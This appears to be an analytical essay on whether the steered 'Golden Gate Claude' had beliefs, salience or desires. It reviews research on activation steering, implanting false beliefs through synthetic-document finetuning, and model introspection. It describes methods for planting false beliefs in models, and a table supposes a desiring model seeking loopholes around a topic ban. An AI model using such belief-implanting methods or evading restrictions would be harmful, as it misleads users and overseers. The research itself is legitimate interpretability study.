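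The most useful account of salience comes from the philosopher Sebastian Watzl. In *Structures of the Mind*, he compares the mind to a newspaper whose stories are perceptions, thoughts and feelings. Attention is the activity of arranging the stories, rather than another story, and it can move one to the front page without changing a word of it. In *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom*, he adds that the arrangement is shaped by both deliberate control and salience. For example, when a phone beeps in a cinema, its salience makes people attend to it against their will.

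Salience in this sense differs from belief because it doesn't represent anything as true. The line between salience and desire is less clear. In *The Ethics of Attention*, Watzl describes salience as the degree to which a mental state "commands prioritization", and he treats this as a kind of imperative. Imperatives are like desires in that both are aimed at making something happen. But attending to the salient thing is enough to satisfy this imperative, while a desire for p is satisfied only if p comes about.

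T. M. Scanlon's theory of desire brings salience and desire closer together. He holds that someone desires p if the thought of p keeps occurring to them in a favourable light, so that their attention keeps going to apparent reasons for p. On this theory, someone who finds a topic extremely salient and always attractive comes close to having a desire. They must also see apparent reasons in its favour, which someone obsessed with a topic need not do.

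The table uses the action-based theory of desire and compares what we should expect of a model with each state.

| | Belief that it is the bridge | Salience of the bridge | Desire for its answers to be about the bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrary evidence | Usually weakens the belief, or the model explains it away | Has nothing to refute, and may bring the bridge up again | Shows that the desire is unmet, and prompts more effort |
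| Inference | The model draws conclusions, such as being made of steel | The model drifts to fog, tolls and other associations | The model works out how to get to the subject |
| Choice of means | Affects how the model pursues its other goals | None, since the bridge turns up wherever it fits | The model picks what it expects to work, and switches if it fails |
| Obstacles, such as a ban on the topic | The model can keep quiet and go on believing | The model slips, even when slipping gains it nothing | The model looks for loopholes or bargains |
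| Satisfaction | None, since a belief is true or false | None, since the pull lasts as long as its cause | The model stops steering once the answer is about the bridge |

These are tendencies, and a model could be in more than one of the states at once. Salience and desire are also harder to tell apart in a chatbot than in a person. A person can think about a bridge all day without mentioning it, but a chatbot acts by producing text, so a topic that dominates its processing soon appears in its actions. Frequent mentions of the bridge therefore can't distinguish salience from desire, and the rows on means and obstacles matter more.

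### Whether a language model has attitudes at all

The table is of little use if language models can't have beliefs or desires. In a well-known argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, said that a simple question-answering system built on a language model doesn't, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it doesn't inhabit the world its users talk about. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that this was advice about how to use the word "belief", not a metaphysical claim. He thinks the word properly applies where someone finds something out and then changes what they say and do. A simple chatbot can't go and look whether a pot is full of water, as a person can.

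Shanahan thinks we need less caution in saying that systems have beliefs as they gain images, tools and bodies. Claude 3 Sonnet could process images, which a text-only chatbot can't do, but it had no way to check whether it was in San Francisco Bay.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest treating a chatbot as if it were playing a character, so that we can use words like "believes" and "wants" for the character without taking them literally of the model. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't tell us whether the clamped model was playing a character who thought it was a bridge or one who couldn't stop talking about bridges.

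Chalmers answers the sceptic by lowering the requirements. We can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without thinking it has a mind. He calls states like these generalized propositional attitudes. We can use them to explain and predict what a system does, whether or not it is conscious or understands anything. In these terms, the three readings of Golden Gate Claude differ on whether the clamp changed how the model represented things, what it aimed at, or only which topic had priority.

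Chalmers's sense of a goal is so broad that the clamping procedure itself arguably has one, because it holds the feature at a set value as a thermostat holds a temperature. But that goal concerns a number inside the network. A generalized desire to talk about the bridge would have to show up in how the model handled the conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein use "belief" and "desire" in their ordinary sense. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models are disposed to act in the stable way that beliefs and desires require. Interpretationism, one of the theories they consider, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. The most serious difficulty they see is that a slight change in the prompt can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply is that each conversation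 produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changing answers, in which case the model may not believe what it says.

A model with fixed weights can still revise its beliefs within a conversation, because it can learn from what appears in its prompt. This applies to Golden Gate Claude too, since it could still process what the user wrote.

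*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and concludes that, on a wide range of theories, language agents can have beliefs and desires. But these agents store natural-language representations that their designers intended to work like beliefs and desires. Golden Gate Claude had no such representations, so the argument doesn't apply directly to it.

Under interpretationism, we can't infer what the clamped model believes from a single sentence without assuming what it desires. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. If the model wanted to answer truthfully, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" suggests a false belief. If it wanted to talk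 about the bridge, it could have given the same answer while representing itself correctly as Claude.

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the best-known interpretationists, accept that two incompatible interpretations can sometimes fit equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. But observing more behaviour can show that one fits better. Suppose a user promised to discuss the bridge for an hour if the model first truthfully said what it was. A model that wanted to talk about the bridge and knew it was Claude would have good reason to say that it was Claude.

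## Belief about itself: being the bridge and being clamped

The best evidence that the clamp gave Claude 3 Sonnet a false belief about itself is its answer in the research paper when asked about its physical form: "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The answer was fluent, in the first person and on the subject. It also replaced the model's usual denial that it has a physical form with a claim incompatible with that denial. The model could have kept the denial and added that it was fond of the bridge, much as it worked the bridge into the pretzel recipe. If a person said this with no sign of joking, we would normally conclude that they believed they were the bridge.

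But a belief should also hold when someone rewords the question, lead to further conclusions, and change when challenged only if there is a reason.

### Rewording, inference and challenge

Rice's conversation comes closest to a test of rewording. Both times the model told Rice that it was Claude, it added that it had no physical form. The first time, it wrote, "I live in the cloud as computer code." So it gave the ordinary model's answer to the paper's question about physical form without being asked.

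The claim that the model believed it was the bridge is most plausible if the paper and the public demonstration used different clamping strengths. The model might have formed the belief at 10 times the feature's maximum activation, but not at a lower setting in the public demonstration. Nothing rules this out, but then the only evidence for the belief is one answer to one question. If the strengths were the same, the model gave opposite answers to essentially the same question, which would be unusual if it believed it was the bridge.

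The evidence that the model drew inferences from being the bridge is also weak. A model that believed it was the bridge should place itself where the bridge is, talk about cars on its deck and refer to the bridge as "I". With Rice, it described the bridge from outside. In the paper, the model mentioned towers and suspension cables, which follow from being the bridge. But these are also among the first things people associate with it, so we can't tell whether the model inferred that it had them or just drifted onto the topic. Better questions would be ones that ordinary writing about the bridge doesn't answer, such as whether the speaker can translate a sentence into French or which company trained it.

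No published conversation shows a user challenging the model's claim "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Rice challenged other claims, and the model usually retracted them at once, so it would probably have retracted this one too. We would learn little from that, because it might have retracted a claim to be Claude just as easily. A fair test would challenge both claims and check which one the model kept making.

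### How the bridge could fill a gap in the answer

The rival explanation does not require a belief about the self. A reply to "What is your physical form?" is likely to begin "I am" or "My physical form is", followed by a noun. The ordinary model is likely to use "an AI model" there, or to say instead that it has no physical form. The clamp adds a large bridge component at every token, so words connected with the bridge become more probable wherever they fit grammatically.

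The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. A language model gives each possible next token a score z and makes its probability proportional to e^z. The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(a) / P(b) = e^(z_a − z_b)

Suppose the ordinary model, after "I am", gives "an" (as in "an AI model") 10,000 times the probability of "the" (as in "the Golden Gate Bridge"). If the clamp raises the score of "the" by 12 relative to "an", "the" becomes about 16 times as likely as "an". These numbers are invented, and the real clamp acts through all the later layers instead of adding a fixed amount to a score. But the example shows how a moderate change to one word's score can replace a very confident answer, even if the model represents itself exactly as before.

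Once the model has written "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", that sentence becomes part of its input. A continuation about orange towers fits the sentence better than one about software, so the rest of the answer tends to stay consistent with it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) observed a similar effect in *Believe It or Not*, a study of implanting false beliefs in language models. They found that a model that reasons in writing before it answers rarely reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning, whether the position was true or false.

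Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives a thought experiment with the same structure. Researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", an ordinary way to start an answer, and the stimulation then makes the next word "love". The finished sentence looks like a report of an inner state, but the model had not recognized any such state before completing it.

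Willison's pelican, which the model gave suspension cables, is the best reason to prefer this explanation. A false belief the model holds about itself can't explain that answer, but a gap in a sentence works the same way whether the sentence is about a pelican or about Claude.

Rice's conversation is also awkward for the explanation. "Who are you?" opens a gap too, but the model filled it with "Claude". Training may have made that answer so probable that the clamp couldn't override it. This is plausible, since developers train chat models heavily on their names, but nobody has measured the probabilities. Without those measurements, the explanation can be made to fit either answer after the fact.

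Filling a gap may be how a language model comes to have a belief. Human beliefs have mechanisms too, so the mechanism alone doesn't settle whether the model had one. A lasting change in how the model represented itself would be evidence of one. Templeton and colleagues tested self-representation more directly. They found a feature that is active on dialogue and the notion of an assistant, and they suspect it helps to produce the model's assistant persona. When they clamped it to −2 times its maximum and asked "Who are you?", the model said that it was a person who was there to help. That clamp weakened something the model plausibly uses to describe itself. The bridge clamp did not target that feature, and in Rice's conversation the model still answered in its assistant persona.

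Even the assistant result could be explained without a change in belief, since making "AI" a less likely answer leaves "a person" as the obvious next candidate. The researchers warn against reading too much into such features. For example, a model may use a feature for emotions when it tells a user that it has none.

A belief could still have started with the model's first sentence. If the user had kept addressing the model as the bridge, it might have treated its own claim as established and kept reasoning from it. The published exchange stops after one answer, so we can't tell whether it would have.

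### What it takes to implant a false belief

Slocum and colleagues use three criteria to distinguish a model that repeats a false claim from one that believes it. They illustrate the criteria with the claim that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F instead of 350°F.

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim where it matters indirectly, for example when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
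- *Robustness* is whether the model keeps to the claim when someone tells it that it has learned something false, asks it to find the error in a text, or has a second model argue against it for four turns.
- *Internal representations* are the last criterion. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true from false statements by the model's activations, and checked where the implanted claim fell.

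They tried to implant 24 false claims in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. The third was synthetic document finetuning, in which they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts set in a world where the claim was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

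| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Good on most claims | Often collapsed under pressure | Mostly resembled true statements, but a stricter probe could tell them apart |
| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Good, except on the most absurd claims | Good, with the same exception | Mostly resembled true statements, and on the most plausible claims even the stricter probe failed |

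The only evidence we have that Golden Gate Claude believed it was the bridge is its direct answer, and a direct answer proves little. The prompted model gave the false answer when asked and even acted on it in later tasks, but it often abandoned the claim once an opponent pointed out contradictions.

The researchers could implant a plausible claim, such as one about a golfer's career, far more securely than an implausible one about basic science. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is similarly implausible, because it contradicts both general knowledge and what developers teach a chat model about itself. If training on 40,000 documents doesn't implant such a claim firmly, a single vector that doesn't encode the claim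 is unlikely to do so.

In early versions of the method, the trained model brought up its new fact when answering unrelated questions. The researchers reduced this by putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document and mixing in the web pages. So a method that does implant beliefs can also make a model raise a subject where it doesn't belong, and Golden Gate Claude's stray mentions of the bridge don't count for or against a belief.

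These tests may be too strict for Golden Gate Claude. Slocum and colleagues mostly looked for standing beliefs, but a clamp could produce only an occurrent one. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares strong steering of a person to obsessive-compulsive disorder or a schizophrenic delusion. A delusion can be firm without spreading to the rest of what someone thinks and does, so poor generality wouldn't rule one out. The point is fair, but it also removes most of the support for the self-belief reading. We call a delusion a belief largely because the person insists on it against all argument, and nobody tried to argue Golden Gate Claude out of its claim to be the bridge.

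The same blog post includes a small test of whether steering can make a model state a false fact. The blogger had Claude run the test on several sizes of Gemma 3, an open model family from Google. Claude asked the models what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the activations at the last word of "The caracara is an owl" minus those at the last word of "The caracara is a hawk". Claude added this vector at increasing strengths and counted how many answers contained "owl". It also asked five easy programming questions to check whether the model still worked.

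Small models had a range of strengths at which they output "owl" and could still program. The largest models had no such range, because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The blogger tested only the three smaller models on two other questions, about Australia's capital and a planet, and again found that the usable range was narrower in larger models.

The blogger suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers, with more redundancy, so a single intervention can't override them all. If so, steering a large model toward a concept is a poor way to change what it takes to be true. But the test was very small and used the simplest kind of steering. It also scored answers by searching for the word "owl", which would count an answer that denied the bird was an owl. The blogger allows that specific false facts may be unusually hard to steer toward, and attributes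 some of the difficulty to inexperience. The more interesting result is that larger models were harder to steer than smaller ones.

This leaves a puzzle about the bridge, since Claude 3 Sonnet made its false statement coherently. One possible answer is that the clamp was near the upper end of the usable range of steering strengths. Lindsey found that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, starts to show what he calls "brain damage" when steered strongly. With a vector for "vegetables", it lost its sense of identity and wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". With one for "dust", it claimed to perceive a speck of dust. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" resembles these statements. The vegetable sentence is weak evidence of a new self-image, though, because in it the model speaks as someone who eats vegetables, not as a vegetable.

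### Asking a model whether someone has altered it

A model could also correctly believe that something was interfering with it. Some users thought they saw signs of this belief when Golden Gate Claude apologized for its slips or said it couldn't help mentioning the bridge.

Lindsey addresses the question with a method he calls concept injection. To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", he gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records its activations just before the reply, and subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". He then tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, asks whether it detects one, and adds the vector while the model processes and answers the question. He can check the answer because he knows what he injected.

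For a trial to count as a success, the model had to say it noticed a thought before mentioning the concept, name the right concept, and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, the production models he tested did not claim to detect a thought in any of 100 trials, so a tendency to always say yes does not explain the successes.

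Lindsey also checked for less interesting explanations. Injection might make a model say yes to anything, but it didn't raise the rate of yes-answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Or injection might make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and saying "I detect a thought" might be the easiest way to bring it up. When Lindsey told the model that it could talk about any concept it liked if it didn't detect a thought, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

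Nobody told Golden Gate Claude that its thoughts might be injected, so the closest comparison is an experiment in which Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injection. Injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but the model seemed to recognize the injected concept in only two of its answers. In one, after researchers injected a vector for "amphitheaters", it described architectural spaces layered within its processing. The model mostly lost its ability to recognize injected concepts when the question didn't tell it what to look for.

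The clamp was probably even harder to notice. Lindsey thinks a model may detect an injection because the activations don't match the rest of the context, and in his main experiment the injection began partway through the prompt. Anthropic clamped the bridge feature at every token from the start, so the model had no unclamped text to compare against. Opus 4.1 also noticed abstract concepts such as "justice" and "betrayal" best, and the bridge is a concrete object.

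### Noticing a state or reading about it afterwards

Lindsey requires that a model's report about its state not depend on what the model has already written. If it does, the model has learned about its state as a reader of the transcript would. In his example, a model steered to obsess about a concept may recognize the obsession after writing a few sentences.

That describes every case of apparent self-awareness in the demonstration. In the apple pie recipe, the model wrote "Whoops" after the orange bridge had appeared in the text. After Rice pointed out the slip, the model told him it couldn't resist. Opus 4.1 gave a similar reply when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. It denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", then stopped and said this was odd. Lindsey didn't count such replies as successes.

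A model can detect that something is wrong without identifying it, and a separate process may produce the name. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected an injection in 54% of coherent trials at the best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones often came later, sometimes after more than 40 words. When the researchers stopped steering before the model began to reply, it detected injections almost as often, but at the later injection layers it mentioned the right concept far less.

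They conclude that the models detect an anomaly without access to its content, and that steering then pushes the right word into the answer. On this account, if a clamped model said "something odd is going on, and it's about the Golden Gate Bridge", only the first half would reflect detection, because the clamping would have made the model mention the bridge anyway.

One of their controls resembles the bridge case. They told Qwen that a researcher might have given it the feeling of having hands and asked whether it noticed this. At one layer and strength, the steered model said yes 29% of the time. It also agreed in 16% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were well below its rate of detecting real injections at that setting, so the researchers still think the detection is real. But the hands result shows that steering can lead a model to claim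 a body even when the steering has nothing to do with bodies. A false physical description can come from steering that makes the model more prone to false answers in general, without the model believing it has that particular body.

Small models may not detect the injection at all. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that when steered small models were asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, injection pushed them toward "yes" in general, enough to explain the apparent detections. The paper acknowledges that much larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem, and Lindsey's check on Opus 4.1 suggests that that model doesn't.

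Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, avoid the influence of steering on the reply by injecting a concept only during the first turn of a conversation and switching it off before they ask about it. The text is then identical with and without the injection. They distinguish four things that researchers might be seeing:

- an output bias, which makes words for the concept more likely while the steering is on
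- anomaly detection, a signal that something is unusual
- concept-specific reporting, in which the model draws on a trace of the concept to answer
- second-order monitoring, in which the model represents its own state as a state

They claim to have found the third and say that none of their results requires the fourth. An output bias alone would explain nearly everything Golden Gate Claude said about its fascination with the bridge. To believe that it was being clamped, the model would need something like the fourth.

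### Evidence carriers and gates

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model arrives at "yes, I detect a thought", which Lindsey did not investigate. Using 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, the paper identifies two groups of features. "Gates" promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Earlier in the network, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" each respond to their own kinds of concept, becoming more active as the injection gets stronger. Together they suppress the gates. The model therefore answers "no" by default and reports a thought only when enough weak evidence builds up to override that default.

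The researchers tested this by intervening on the gates. When they reset the top gates to their no-injection values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, although the injected vector was still there. When they gave the gates their steered values in a run with no injection, the model reported a thought up to 25% of the time.

The ability depends on how developers train the model after it has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma, which has none of this later training, reported a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. OLMo is another open model, with public checkpoints from every stage of training. Its ability to tell trials with a thought from those without was absent after training on good answers alone, and first appeared with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

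The same later training also suppresses the ability. Chat models learn to refuse certain requests, and other researchers had found that much of this behaviour depends on a single direction in the activations. When Macar and colleagues removed that direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They attribute this to models learning to deny having thoughts or inner states as they learn to refuse. Training models on answers that affirm such states also increased detection.

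Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar division of labour with a stricter test. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions in a prompt, or at none, and asked the model which position it was. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't rely on its own earlier output. Three smaller models from different families named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These averages are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the concepts each model handled best. A vector of the same size in a random direction didn't work, so the models weren't just responding to a large disturbance.

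Certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, influenced whether the model reported a change at all. One or two others in a later layer helped it pick the position. Resetting the first group tended to make the model answer "none" even though the later heads still had information about where the injection was, so a denial doesn't show that the information is missing.

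### How far to trust what the clamped model said about itself

This makes "I am not obsessed" rather weak evidence. Chat models learn to give this kind of denial, and an unclamped Claude 3 Sonnet would probably have said much the same if a user had accused it of being obsessed with trains. We can't conclude from the denial that the model had looked for an obsession and found none, or that it was hiding one.

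Lindsey's criteria for introspection include that a report be accurate, that it depend on the state it describes, and that the model not get it from its own output. These three criteria sort Golden Gate Claude's best-known remarks quite well. The middle columns are partly estimates, because we have a matched answer from the ordinary model only for the first remark.

| Remark | Accurate? | Did it depend on the clamp? | Could the model have got it from the text? |
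| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" | No | Yes | No |
| "My name is Claude" | Yes | Probably not | No, but training had taught it the answer |
| "I'm not actually obsessed" | Doubtful, given how it behaved | Probably not | No, the text pointed the other way |
| It "couldn't resist" | Roughly | Yes | Yes, Rice had just pointed out the slip |

None of the remarks meets all three criteria. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" does carry information about the model's internal state. An engineer who knew nothing about the clamp could have read it and guessed correctly that something to do with the bridge was overactive. But the remark is evidence of this in the way that slurred speech is evidence of drinking, even if everything the speaker says is wrong.

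The research on introspection mostly concerns other models and other methods of steering them. Lindsey tested Claude 3 Sonnet, but the best results came from Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic released a year or more after the Golden Gate demonstration. He also found some older Claude models reluctant to do introspective exercises, so a poor score could reflect unwillingness as well as inability. He derived his vectors from prompts about single words, not from an autoencoder, and his steering strengths are not on the same scale as multiples of a feature's maximum activation. A clamped Claude 3 Sonnet might have done better or worse than these experiments suggest.

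Anthropic could find out by combining the two methods. It would clamp the bridge feature in half of a set of new conversations, open every conversation by asking whether anything was interfering with the model, and score the first token of the reply, before the model could mention a bridge.

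## Belief about the conversation: the clamp as false evidence

When Rice asked who it was, Golden Gate Claude said it was Claude, but it might still have taken the conversation to be about the Golden Gate Bridge. The clamp would more naturally cause this mistake than a false belief about what the model is. The bridge feature normally indicates that the bridge has come up in the text. The clamp kept the feature on throughout, even in the user's message, so the later layers received that signal where the text didn't mention the bridge.

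### Why a constant signal still has an effect

A signal is evidence only if it varies with the thing it is about. Suppose the bridge feature is strongly active on 90% of tokens that concern the bridge and on 0.001% of tokens that don't (these figures are invented). Strong activation then multiplies the odds that a token concerns the bridge by 90,000. Under the clamp, the feature is strongly active on 100% of both kinds of token, so the multiplier is 1 and strong activation is no evidence that a token concerns the bridge.

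The later layers don't adjust for this. They learned to use the feature from text in which it varied with the topic, so they respond to a high value roughly as they would to a real mention of the bridge. A person can ignore a smoke alarm they know is stuck, but Claude 3 Sonnet could have ignored the bridge feature only if it had detected that something was holding it on. The experiments on introspection give little reason to think it could detect this.

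This account has two difficulties. First, the later layers never learned in training what a value as high as the clamp's means. Second, a feature in the middle of a language model may help predict the next words as well as record what the text is about. When a text is about the bridge, the next words probably will be too, so training does little to separate the model's representations of these two facts. If the later layers use the feature mainly to choose words, the clamp could fill the answers with mentions of the bridge without misrepresenting the user's message. To tell whether the clamp misrepresents the message or only changes the choice of words, we need a case where a false premise leads to something other than talk about the premise.

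### An error message for correct code

The best case, from the same paper, is a feature that is active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It is also active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, but not on typos in English prose. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code.

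When they clamped this feature to a high value on bug-free code, the model continued with an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. When they also added the symbol that marks the start of a new line of code, the model rewrote the code without the bug, though this last result depended heavily on the details of the prompt.

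If the clamp had only made errors more salient, the model might have written a paragraph about debugging. Instead it produced an error message, which is the right continuation if the code is faulty. This evidence isn't conclusive, because code is likely to be followed by either a result or an error message, and the clamp may simply have made the words of an error message more probable.

That explanation works less well for another feature, which is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on "bar" if the program defines "bar" as addition or if "bar" calls another function that adds, but not if "bar" multiplies. The researchers say that clamping this feature on code with no addition "tricked" the model into believing that someone had asked it to execute an addition. A general tendency to talk about addition wouldn't be enough for this, because the model has to apply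 the false premise to the particular code in front of it.

These are single examples without success rates, but they make it plausible that a clamped feature can act as a false premise about the text. It is harder to establish whether the bridge feature did so. A program with an error should behave differently from one without, but when a conversation is about the bridge, the main consequence is that people in it talk about the bridge.

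### Putting steering and text on one scale

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea that steering changes what a model believes in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a language model as if it were estimating the probability that a concept *c* applies, given its input. Examples in the prompt are evidence about *c*, while steering changes the prior, the probability of *c* before any evidence.

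They work with the odds *o*, the probability that *c* applies divided by the probability that it doesn't, and take the logarithm so that separate influences add up:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here *m* is the steering strength and *N* is the number of examples in the prompt that fit the concept. The constant *b* is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and *a* is the amount each unit of steering adds to them. The constants γ and α set the weight of the examples, and α makes each further example count less than the one before.

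The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If the model's log-odds for a concept are a weighted sum of the entries in its activation, then adding *m* times the concept's direction changes the log-odds by the same amount for every input, and that amount is proportional to *m*.

Converting log-odds back into a probability gives an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the concept becomes more likely than not:

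N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, if a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, then log o = 2m − 6 + √N. The table gives the resulting probability that the concept applies.

| Steering strength m | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 36 examples | Examples needed for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 36 |
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 16 |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 4 |
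| 3 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 0 |

Each unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds, but its effect on behaviour depends on how likely the model already was to apply the concept. With four examples in the prompt, the first unit raises that probability by about 10 percentage points, and the next two raise it by another 76. Near the threshold, a small change in steering or in the prompt can greatly change what the model does. Steering can also replace examples in the prompt. At a strength of 3, this model is as likely as not to apply the concept with no examples.

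Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They showed it between 0 and 128 questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning, and then asked whether it would say various statements. At the same time, they steered it with a vector for the persona. They fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour, then predicted its answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Across five personas, the predicted probabilities correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted thresholds correlated with the actual thresholds at 0.97. The formula also worked well on two other small models and on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

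Steering stopped working beyond a strength that varied with the persona. Past that point, the probability of a matching answer drifted back toward 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no question. The experiments used vectors made from contrasting answers and tested only choices between a concept and its absence. The paper lists steering with autoencoder features, the method behind Golden Gate Claude, as future work.

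If the formula does carry over, the clamp would be a prior conviction rather than the false evidence I have described so far. It would be like a doctor overdiagnosing measles because they arrived convinced that most patients have it, rather than because of a faulty test.

The two would have different effects over a long text. If the clamp gives the model fresh evidence at every token, the model's confidence that the text is about the bridge should grow as the text gets longer, even if the text never mentions the bridge. If the clamp only shifts the prior, its effect stays the same size, and enough text about something else should outweigh it.

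The public conversations can't settle this, because the user's and the model's remarks about the bridge stayed in the model's input and were real evidence that the conversation was about it. Once Rice had asked about the bridge and proposed a game of not mentioning it, the bridge was the topic, and a model that believed so was right. Only replies to requests unrelated to the bridge can reveal a false belief about the topic.

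### What "belief" means here

The close fit shows that the effects of steering and examples add on the log-odds scale, but not that the result is a belief. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the probability of a persona-matching answer equals the model's belief in the persona, so they use "belief" to mean a tendency to give such answers. The same curve could have described the result if steering had made the model want to sound like a psychopath.

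A later study comes closer to testing belief in the ordinary sense, because the model has to judge a text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The ratings rose and fell sensibly with the plot. Simple probes also predicted them from the model's activations on the story, before it was asked about emotions, with a typical error of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

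The study describes these judgements as positions in a "conceptual belief space", in which similar concepts lie close together. Its layout for emotions closely matched one that psychologists had derived from human ratings. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and the distance between two emotions helped to predict how much steering toward one changed the other (a correlation of 0.65). For a set of arbitrary concepts, the layout was less clear and steering had more effect on concepts it wasn't aimed at.

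When the researchers steered along a probe's direction at a single layer, later layers cancelled the effect, so they had to steer seven layers at once. Vectors made by contrasting two sets of texts worked at one layer. Whether later layers cancel a false signal therefore depends on how researchers construct it.

These ratings have several of the causal relations that functionalists expect of a belief. They depend on what the model reads, the model reports them when asked, and a change in one brings roughly appropriate changes in others. A steered model that rates a sad story as happy has also made a mistake about something outside itself. Neither study tests whether the model uses the judgement to choose a means to an end. In Chalmers's generalized sense, the ratings are probably beliefs, but the persona answers could be beliefs, goals or habits of speech.

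Spillover fits Golden Gate Claude well. The bridge feature's neighbours include Alcatraz and, further away, Yosemite and Lake Tahoe, and the model often wrote about the fog and the bay when it wasn't naming the bridge. But associations between topics would have the same effect. The concepts in the story study also apply to a story as a whole rather than to a particular character in it, so a belief of that kind could be "this text is about the bridge" but not "the speaker is the bridge".

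### Copying a sentence while naming another word

The simplest version of the false-evidence reading is that the model hallucinates its input, processing "how should I spend $10?" as if the user had typed something about the bridge. Lindsey tested this for concept injection. He gave a model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", over the tokens of that sentence only. One version of the prompt asked the model to repeat the sentence, another asked what word it thought about when it read the sentence, and both told it to answer immediately.

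He used 50 pairs of sentences and words and injection strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A repetition counted as correct only if it contained the whole sentence. To score the model's attempt to name the injected word, a second model chose which of ten words the answer was most related to, so guessing would succeed about one time in ten. Claude Opus 4.1 could both copy the sentence and name the injected word at intermediate strengths in a certain range of layers. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but every model in the comparison, including Claude 3 Sonnet, did well above chance.

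This is good evidence that an injected concept need not overwrite the text. Lindsey proposes that the model uses different information to answer the two questions. Attention heads in early layers may retrieve the written words, while others in later layers retrieve the more abstract content that the injection has changed. Golden Gate Claude's answers also show that the user's words still affected it, since it replied to a question about $10 with something that costs money.

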